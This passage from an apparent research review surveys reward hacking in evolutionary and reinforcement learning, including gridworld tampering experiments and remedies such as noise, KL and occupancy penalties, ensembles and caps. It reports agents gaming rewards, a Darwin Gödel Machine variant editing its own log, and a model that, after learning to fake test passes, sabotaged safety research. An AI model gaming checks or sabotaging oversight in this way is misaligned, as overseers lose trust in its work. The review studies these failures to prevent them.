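| Novelty search, task-specific | Ideal solution found in all ten runs, though some lost it for a time | Some honest attempts |
| NSLC, task-specific | Ideal solution kept in all ten runs | Honest attempts, but not reliably good ones |
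| MAP-Elites, task-specific | Ideal solution kept in all ten runs | Honest attempts, but not reliably good ones |
| Novelty search, generic | No safe agents at the end | No good honest agents |
| NSLC, generic | Ideal solution kept in many runs | Every agent in all ten final populations tampered |
| MAP-Elites, generic | Ideal solution kept in most runs | No good honest agents |

With task-specific descriptors, the two quality-diversity algorithms clearly did better than NEAT. The reason is clearest in Rocks and Diamonds, where tampering usually increases the reward only if rocks end up in the goal area. Because the descriptor records where the rocks end up, most exploits fall in different cells from the intended solution, even though the descriptor doesn't record whether the agent stepped on a switch.

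In Tomato Watering, the task-specific descriptor nearly specified the intended behaviour. One of its two measures was the number of plants the agent watered, which is almost what the safety score measures. MAP-Elites didn't maximise this number, but it was designed to fill cells for high values as well as low ones. A designer who could count the plants watered could have rewarded that count. Nilsen acknowledges that the descriptor may be unrealistically specific.

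The generic descriptors worked well only in Rocks and Diamonds, where the best safety score of each run did not differ significantly between the generic and task-specific versions of NSLC and MAP-Elites. In Tomato Watering, all three diversity algorithms did significantly worse with generic descriptors. Many different lists of moves lead to the bucket tile, so a population can look diverse by this measure even if every agent in it tampers.

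Nilsen suggests the difference between the tasks comes from how hard tampering is. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering takes more skill than the honest solution. In Tomato Watering, every algorithm that used the reward found the highest-scoring exploit within the first 100 evaluations, and Nilsen thinks such an easy exploit removes the pressure to develop the skills that honest watering needs. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. In Tomato Watering, for example, plants dry out at random, so the same agent can score well in one episode and badly in the next.

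Besides lacking a descriptor, NEAT replaces most of its population in every generation, whereas NSLC and MAP-Elites replace a candidate only with one that is better by their own rules. NEAT's population was 200, while MAP-Elites had 10,000 cells available in Rocks and Diamonds. Some of the other algorithms' advantage over NEAT may therefore come from storing more candidates for longer. To test this, one could give NEAT an equally large archive of randomly chosen earlier candidates and count the honest ones in it.

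### The reinforcement learning results

Leike and colleagues had already trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C (a policy gradient method) and Rainbow (a descendant of Q-learning), on Tomato Watering. Both earned high reward but a low hidden score, because they learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Tomato Watering is the only task the two studies share, since the original set of gridworlds doesn't include Rocks and Diamonds.

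Nilsen's algorithms practiced for 100 times as many episodes as those of Leike and colleagues. Nilsen chose one million evaluations to match the earlier experiments, but those had run for one million time steps, which is only 10,000 episodes at 100 steps each. NEAT found the exploit almost at once, so the extra practice is unlikely to explain why it tampered, but that practice may have helped the diversity algorithms find honest agents.

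The two studies also report their results differently. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds, dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs and averaged the rest. If the worst runs were those with the least reward, this would have removed any that failed to find the bucket. Nilsen's main measure was the best safety score in a final population of many agents. A2C and Rainbow each produce one policy per run, so they had no population from which to pick the best.

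The advantage of quality-diversity search depends on which candidates one counts, and it disappears if one compares only each algorithm's highest-reward agent. In Tomato Watering, the top agents of NEAT, NSLC and MAP-Elites all used the bucket. In Rocks and Diamonds, the top agents of both quality-diversity algorithms scored well above 93, which is impossible without tampering.

Leike and colleagues' other tasks with flawed rewards had mostly similar results. Both reinforcement learning algorithms pushed the box into the corner, steered a boat back and forth over one reward tile instead of around the track, and took a forbidden short cut whenever a supervisor was absent. They behaved differently in a task with a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent and a button that disables the tile. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, because the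 two algorithms learn differently from an interrupted episode. Two algorithms from the same family can thus respond differently to a flaw, even without any attempt to make their behaviour diverse.

### Keeping an honest agent and choosing it

In Nilsen's experiment, diversity preserved agents that did not game the reward, but it did not make exploits rarer. In Rocks and Diamonds, average reward kept rising and average safety kept falling during the task-specific runs of NSLC and MAP-Elites, although the ideal solution stayed in the population. In Tomato Watering, both populations' average reward eventually exceeded the best safety score, which suggests that most agents were tampering. A user who picks the highest-reward agent would therefore get an exploit, as with NEAT.

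Diversity may even produce more kinds of exploit. Nilsen expects evolutionary algorithms to be more likely than reinforcement learning to find loopholes because their solutions are more varied, and describes quality-diversity algorithms as good at finding simulator bugs. The evidence is anecdotal, so it can't establish how often this happens. But the expectation is reasonable, since an algorithm that fills every cell will also fill those that only an exploit can reach.

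Someone still has to pick out an agent that doesn't tamper. A later journal version of the experiment demonstrates a simple method, which ranks all the agents in a final population by reward and tests them from the top down until it finds one that doesn't tamper. The method found such an agent with a good score in every population that NSLC and MAP-Elites had evolved with task-specific descriptors. When evolution takes a lot of computation, searching a finished population can take much less than correcting the reward and starting again.

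The demonstration recognised tampering by using the hidden safety score: an agent counted as safe if its reward equalled that score in three test episodes. Outside an experiment, nobody has that score, so a person or a detector has to judge each agent. The judging has to be very accurate because the exploits come first in the ranking. Suppose 100 exploits rank above the best honest agent and the reviewer misses 1% of exploits. The chance of missing at least one is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case the procedure stops at an exploit before reaching the honest agent.

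Neither the reward nor the behaviour alone is enough to tell which agent is doing what the designer intended. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent cannot know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like switching on a sprinkler. A quality-diversity algorithm has no more information about this than A2C does, but it delays the choice between solutions, so someone who knows what the designer wanted can still make it.

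Nilsen also raises the possibility of behaviour tampering. An agent that can change its reward function might also be able to change the descriptor, and so appear novel while behaving like the other agents. None of the agents in the experiment could do this, but the variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its own log altered a measurement in much the same way. A descriptor computed from records that the candidate writes could be tampered with in the same way.

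### Open-ended search

Novelty search and MAP-Elites usually work on a fixed task, so they eventually run out of new behaviour. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, often by changing the tasks as well. POET, introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. But within each course, an evolution strategy trains a walker on an ordinary reward, so the walker can exploit a flaw in that reward or in the simulator as easily as it could on a fixed course.

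OMNI, introduced in 2023, addresses a different problem. A system that generates its own tasks can produce endless variations that are easy to learn but pointless, such as collecting one stone, then two, then three. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The model's judgments replace a hand-written measure of novelty, but they are still a specification. If the model rates tasks by their descriptions, a search could produce trivial tasks with impressive descriptions, and a person would have to inspect the tasks as well as the descriptions to notice the problem.

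Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search is harder to control than search with an objective. They distinguish three levels:

- **The ideal objective** is what the experimenter wants, including that nothing harmful happens.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually selects for.
- **Agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can themselves learn.

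In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct attempt to specify the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful. An experimenter might reward survival and reproduction in the hope that intelligence will emerge, as it did in nature. The reward is so loosely linked to the aim that a failure may not look like gaming, because the experimenter may have guessed wrong rather than left a loophole.

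Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people want food and sex, and they use birth control. Measured by reproduction, this is a failure, and hunger that once aided survival now contributes to obesity. But they also argue that most of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans don't devote everything to reproduction. A designer might therefore want agents to depart from the incentives that produced them. This makes it harder to say what safety requires, since the departure could be towards or away from what the designer wanted.

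They don't claim that control is impossible. People bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, which shows that selection can redirect the products of an open-ended process. On the other hand, the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great damage and left the pest untouched. Ecoffet and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from such cases and propose experiments instead:

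- Run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. How far they diverge would show how predictable the search is.
- Require MAP-Elites to find good solutions for a list of desirable cells without ever discovering high-scoring solutions for a list of undesirable ones.
- Train POET's walkers in one simulator and test them in another with different physical constants.

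Unlike Nilsen's, the second experiment would measure whether a diverse search can avoid exploits, not just keep legitimate candidates alongside them. It needs a list of undesirable behaviours in advance, so it can't cover an exploit that nobody has thought of. The third experiment is closer to a hidden test. A walker that relies on an error in the first simulator would probably fail in the second simulator, but a legitimate walker that had overfitted to the first might fail too.

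*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints suited to an early stage of an open-ended search may stop working later, so people have to keep updating them. This fits Ofria's experience, since he had to revise his test each time the self-copying programs evolved past it. The paper also treats alignment as a distinct problem for open-ended systems because they don't optimise a fixed, explicit objective. That goes too far if it means that the usual kind of gaming disappears, because each walker in POET still has a reward even though POET has no final objective.

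### Diversity in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, like evolutionary search, can produce a set of different policies. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study of automated testing for the ice hockey game NHL26, trains agents to end up in different states from earlier ones by withholding reward for behaviour too similar to what those agents did. A game tester might want a collection of exploits, but for someone who needs one policy that does the task as intended, it again matters whether the measure of difference separates such policies from exploits.

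In Tomato Watering, a diversity measure based on the final state might not reduce gaming. If the first agent ended its episode on the bucket tile, the next could stand there for 90 steps and then walk away. It would count as different because it ended somewhere else, but it would still collect about 49 points, over three times what an agent gets by actually watering the tomatoes.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* also describes DOMiNO, an earlier method that compares how often policies visit each state and take each action there. By that measure, the agent that leaves the bucket tile near the end would look much like the one that stays. DOMiNO also balances diversity against the task's reward, using a setting defined relative to the highest achievable reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, the honest solution earns 93 of a possible 300 points, or 31%. If every policy had to earn, for example,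 90% of the maximum, the set could contain many ways of tampering but no honest policy. MAP-Elites has no such minimum, so it can keep a low-scoring candidate if nothing better falls into its cell.

Rewarding variety within a single policy is another approach. In the SocioHack experiments, a bonus for varied answers made no clear difference to the share of loopholes found, but the researchers counted only loopholes and did not check whether honest plans survived. Go-Explore keeps an archive of varied situations, and its policy still learned to sacrifice lives. A closer comparison with Nilsen's results would use reinforcement learning to train a set of policies on the same two gridworlds, with the same descriptors and number of episodes as MAP-Elites. It would keep the same number of policies as MAP-Elites and report how many tampered and whether the highest-scoring one did.

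## Changes to rewards, simulators and evaluators

Keeping a population diverse does not lower the score of any exploit, but a designer can try to do so by changing the simulator, the reward or the evaluator. For example, potential-based shaping lowers the score an agent can get by going in circles to collect rewards.

### How much noise a simulator needs

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether noise stops evolution from exploiting errors in a simulator. They built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and evolved neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. The simulated noise was either zero, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or double that amount, with five runs for each task and noise level. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and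 scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Simulated noise | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one network circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left this route. It then hit obstacles because the network couldn't sense them on one side.

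Evolution also exploited excess noise. One network from the double-noise runs could face the lamp and drive forward only when noise raised the readings of two sensors at once. This seldom happened on the real robot, which therefore jittered from side to side and barely advanced. The marks are subjective and each average covers only five runs, but these two failures show that evolution can exploit noise itself.

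Jakobi (1997) concludes in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a simulator should vary between trials. If noise has the same strength in every trial, a network can come to depend on it. Jakobi's simulator slightly varies the features that a behaviour is supposed to use, so that networks learn to tolerate small errors in the model. Other features exist only because the program needs some value for them, and the simulator varies these so widely that no network can score reliably by using them.

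He tested this on a T-shaped maze, in which the robot passes a light on one side of a corridor and must turn towards that side at the junction. His simulation moved the robot from one plain corridor into the middle of another, facing the wall, instead of modelling the junction. The simulated wall behind the robot therefore did not match the maze, and the sensor readings of that wall were high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Fitness was the average over ten trials.

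One of the evolved networks then completed all 60 trials on a real robot. Twenty were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were never narrower than 13 cm. The run took about four hours of computing, compared with 17 months for the same number of trials on a real robot. The main drawback is that the designer has to find every feature that a network shouldn't use. Too much variation also prevents any reliable network from evolving.

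### An unreliable exploit can still win

Variation helps only if an exploit fails often enough to bring its average score below that of honest behaviour. Suppose honest behaviour scores 100 points in every trial, while an exploit scores more when it works and nothing when it fails. If the exploit scores 200 points when it works, it has the higher average only if it works in more than half of the trials. If it scores 10,000, it needs to work in only slightly more than 1% of them.

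The Q*bert bug was an exploit of this kind, since it failed in most test games but gave the network that used it by far the highest average score. Ranking networks by median score would have removed that advantage, and capping the score would have reduced it.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Jakobi's method requires a designer to know what to vary, and Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that he gives no general way to choose. For a legged robot, the simulation errors come from slipping feet and unstable gaits, and it is hard to see where to add noise. They evolved gaits for a four-legged robot, using the distance covered in ten seconds as fitness. Over ten runs, the best gait averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality.

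Each gait depended on just two numbers, so they could map the possibilities with 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulation had four main peaks of high fitness, while reality seemed to have only one. But many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so the simulator was accurate for some good solutions. Their transferability approach tries to keep the search among those:

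1. The simulator runs each gait and records the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, the gait that differs most from the rest goes onto the real robot.
3. From these tests, the system learns to predict how far a gait's real path will depart from its simulated one.
4. Evolution maximises both the simulated distance and the predicted agreement with reality.
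5. At the end, the system picks the gait with the greatest simulated distance among those above a chosen level of agreement.

With about ten real tests per run, this approach produced gaits that went further on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. It did not find the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm. The approach requires a real robot and a suitable threshold for agreement. The prediction is also a new proxy, so evolution could find gaits that are wrongly predicted to transfer. Testing gaits from the current population on the robot helps correct such errors.

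### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, a close relative of Jakobi's method used in reinforcement learning, varies properties such as friction, mass and size between training episodes. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI used PPO to train a simulated robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. On the real hand, a policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row before failing, compared with 0 for one trained without it. Randomisation raised the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about three years to about 100 years.

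Jakobi's method, transferability and domain randomisation all work by making an exploit unreliable. Jakobi's method and domain randomisation vary the simulation at random so that an exploit fails in some trials, while transferability relies on the exploit failing on the real robot, which serves as one more variation of the environment. Mouret and colleagues draw this connection, suggesting that tests in many different contexts could replace those on the robot.

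Varying the simulator has worked with both evolution and reinforcement learning, but the tasks were too different to tell which benefits more. The experiments measured transfer to real robots, and poor transfer doesn't always mean gaming. A gait that doesn't exploit the simulator can still fail because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Varying the simulator also doesn't fix a bad reward, such as the one that led the arm to flip its brick.

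### Limits on the states a policy visits

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to one that people already trust. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing their occupancy measures instead, meaning how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there.

The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing visited states matters when small changes add up. In a simulated insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the trusted policy, so a penalty on actions stays small. After many steps, however, the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range, so a penalty on visited states is much larger.

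The paper also proves a guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations that the trusted policy meets. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how much the two occupancy measures differ. It grows very quickly if the new policy often does things the trusted one rarely does. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a divergence of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19. At a divergence of 5, the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.43, so the new policy could be worse than the trusted one. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does anything the trusted policy never does.

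The table shows the median true reward over five runs in each of four tasks. Rewards for traffic and insulin are in thousands. For the penalty on actions, the table shows the result of the better of two versions.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
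| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Comparing both states and actions gave better results than comparing actions alone in every task. It achieved most of the gain from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but improved little on the trusted policy in the pandemic task. In the traffic task, comparing states alone scored −2.18, which was worse than comparing actions.

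These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer without the true reward can't tune the penalty this way, so the table shows what the methods can achieve with ideal settings. The penalty on states also requires a second network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, so the extra network brings no benefit.

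### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

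For a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the tighter guarantee raises the minimum gain at r = 0.8 only from 0.19 to 0.20. At r = 0.3, it lowers the maximum possible loss from 1.16 to 0.65, though neither version guarantees any improvement. The tighter guarantee therefore matters mainly when the proxy is poor.

In five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than the one in *Correlated Proxies*. This is expected, since it trains for the worst case, but its average reward was also higher and less variable across a wide range of correlations. However, the designer has to choose the correlation r without seeing the true reward. The worst-case reward can also be arbitrarily bad in situations that the trusted policy never encounters, so the method avoids good solutions there along with exploits.

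### Which limits evolution could use

Both studies used gradient-based learners. An evolutionary algorithm can't always use the same penalties, because many evolved policies are deterministic and have no spread of action probabilities to compare.

If a language model always picks the most probable token, its KL divergence from the reference model is easy to compute, because it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to the chosen answer. An evolution strategy could subtract this divergence from each copy's score, which would have allowed a fairer comparison with GRPO in the conciseness experiment.

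For a robot whose motors can take any speed, the same calculation gives infinity, because a reference policy spreads its probability over infinitely many speeds. Comparing visited states avoids this problem because it needs only a record of where each robot went. The extra computation comes from the second network, which compares one policy with the trusted policy. A genetic algorithm with 1,000 varied candidates would need 1,000 comparisons in each generation. The copies in an evolution strategy are more alike, so they might share one comparison.

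### Ensembles and caps

Remedies that change only the final score work with both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. One is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Suppose three models score an honest answer 6, 6 and 6, and an exploit 9, 9 and 2. The exploit has the higher average, but using the minimum score instead would favor the honest answer.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) tested cautious scoring with an ensemble of reward models, using an artificial hidden score like Gao and colleagues'. With best-of-n, cautious scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved results by up to 70%. With PPO, it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Neither test covers many generations of evolution.

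An ensemble requires training and running several reward models, and its benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each of five models independently had a 20% chance of overrating an exploit, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases, compared with once in five if they all shared the same flaw. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

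Capping the reward limits how much an exploit can increase it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method resisted hacking through two full passes over the training data, and its win rate on a standard test of chat models was at least five percentage points higher than that of competing methods.

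In a genetic algorithm that selects by rank, capping scores changes nothing unless it creates ties. For example, Vesper's false circle packings would still have beaten every real one if their scores had been capped at the highest value that geometry allows. If legitimate solutions can reach the cap, an exploit can at best tie with them. But with a cap that low, the search also can't rank excellent solutions above good ones.

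### Why repaired loopholes come back

The most common remedy is to fix each loophole when someone notices it. Wang and colleagues point out that many different behaviours receive the same score because an evaluator reduces a complicated behaviour to a number. A fix that lowers the score of one exploit can leave similar exploits unaffected. The researchers conclude that occasional fixes aren't enough.

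Krcah's second fitness function for jumping had this weakness, since it ruled out tall towers but still let a creature gain height without jumping. Ofria's first repair had the same weakness, because his programs could still behave differently during the test and afterwards, and this problem lasted until there was no separate test.

Whether repeated repair ever finishes depends on how many new loopholes each repair opens. Suppose that an evaluator starts with m loopholes, and that each repair closes one but opens b new ones on average. If b is below 1, the expected total number of repairs is

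m / (1 − b)

With ten loopholes, that is 20 repairs if b = 0.5 and 100 if b = 0.9. If b is above 1, the repairs may never end. A patch that forbids one trick but leaves its cause in place probably has a high b, because the next variant counts as a new loophole. In the cache experiment, by contrast, checking the length of the list closed off every policy that kept too many tokens.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates the repair of reward functions in reinforcement learning. Its method learns a correction to a hand-written reward from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, trains a new policy with the corrected reward, and repeats. The paper proves a limit on the total reward lost over these rounds in environments with finitely many states. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but it relies on people recognising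 the better behaviour.

Even when the process of fixing errors seems complete, a stronger search may still find errors that a weaker one missed, as the dormant error in the Montezuma's Revenge counter showed.

### Updating the evaluator during the search

A learned evaluator can also keep learning while the search runs. In the 2017 experiment that produced the deceptive robot hand, Christiano and colleagues compared a reward model that kept receiving new human judgements with one trained only on early behaviour. With the fixed model, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, producing endless rallies. New judgements correct such errors because people see what the agent is currently doing. New judgements wouldn't have corrected the robot hand's behaviour, because people looking through the same camera would have approved of it again. Wang and colleagues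 warn that an evaluator and a policy can develop the same blind spot this way.

In 1990, Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which sort numbers through a fixed sequence of comparisons, together with the test cases used to score them. Test cases scored well when networks failed on them. The best network needed 61 comparisons with evolving tests and 65 with ordinary ones, while the record was 60. This is evidence that changing the tests can help a search, though Hillis's aim was to keep the search from getting stuck rather than to count exploits.

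Changing an evaluator partway through a run affects evolutionary search and reinforcement learning differently. MAP-Elites and AlphaEvolve store candidates with their scores, so an exploit found before the change keeps its inflated score until it is evaluated again. Rescoring a large archive can take a lot of computation, but it removes the exploit completely. A reinforcement learner has no archive to rescore because the exploit is part of its policy. Further training has to make the behaviour less likely, or training has to resume from an earlier version of the policy.

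### Limiting the effects of gaming

All these remedies aim to make gaming rarer, but with language models it can also be worth limiting what else a model learns when it games a reward. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to them. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success.

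The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers then added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Their explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model that it is the kind of system that misbehaves, and that permission to cheat prevents this. Inoculation doesn't stop the reward hacking itself, so someone who wants working code still gets programs that only appear to pass their tests.

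Two works from 2026 question how far the benefit extends. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until particular triggers appear. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post by Maxime Riché and a co-author, makes a related criticism. A model may learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one used in training, so tests with ordinary prompts would make it look safer than it is. One check is to test the model both with and without the inoculation prompt.

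Inoculation has no equivalent in classic evolutionary search, because random mutation involves no instructions. Researchers could try it in ThetaEvolve, which trains the model that writes its programs. Using an evaluator with a known flaw, they could train one model with the permissive prompt and one without it, then test both on unrelated work.
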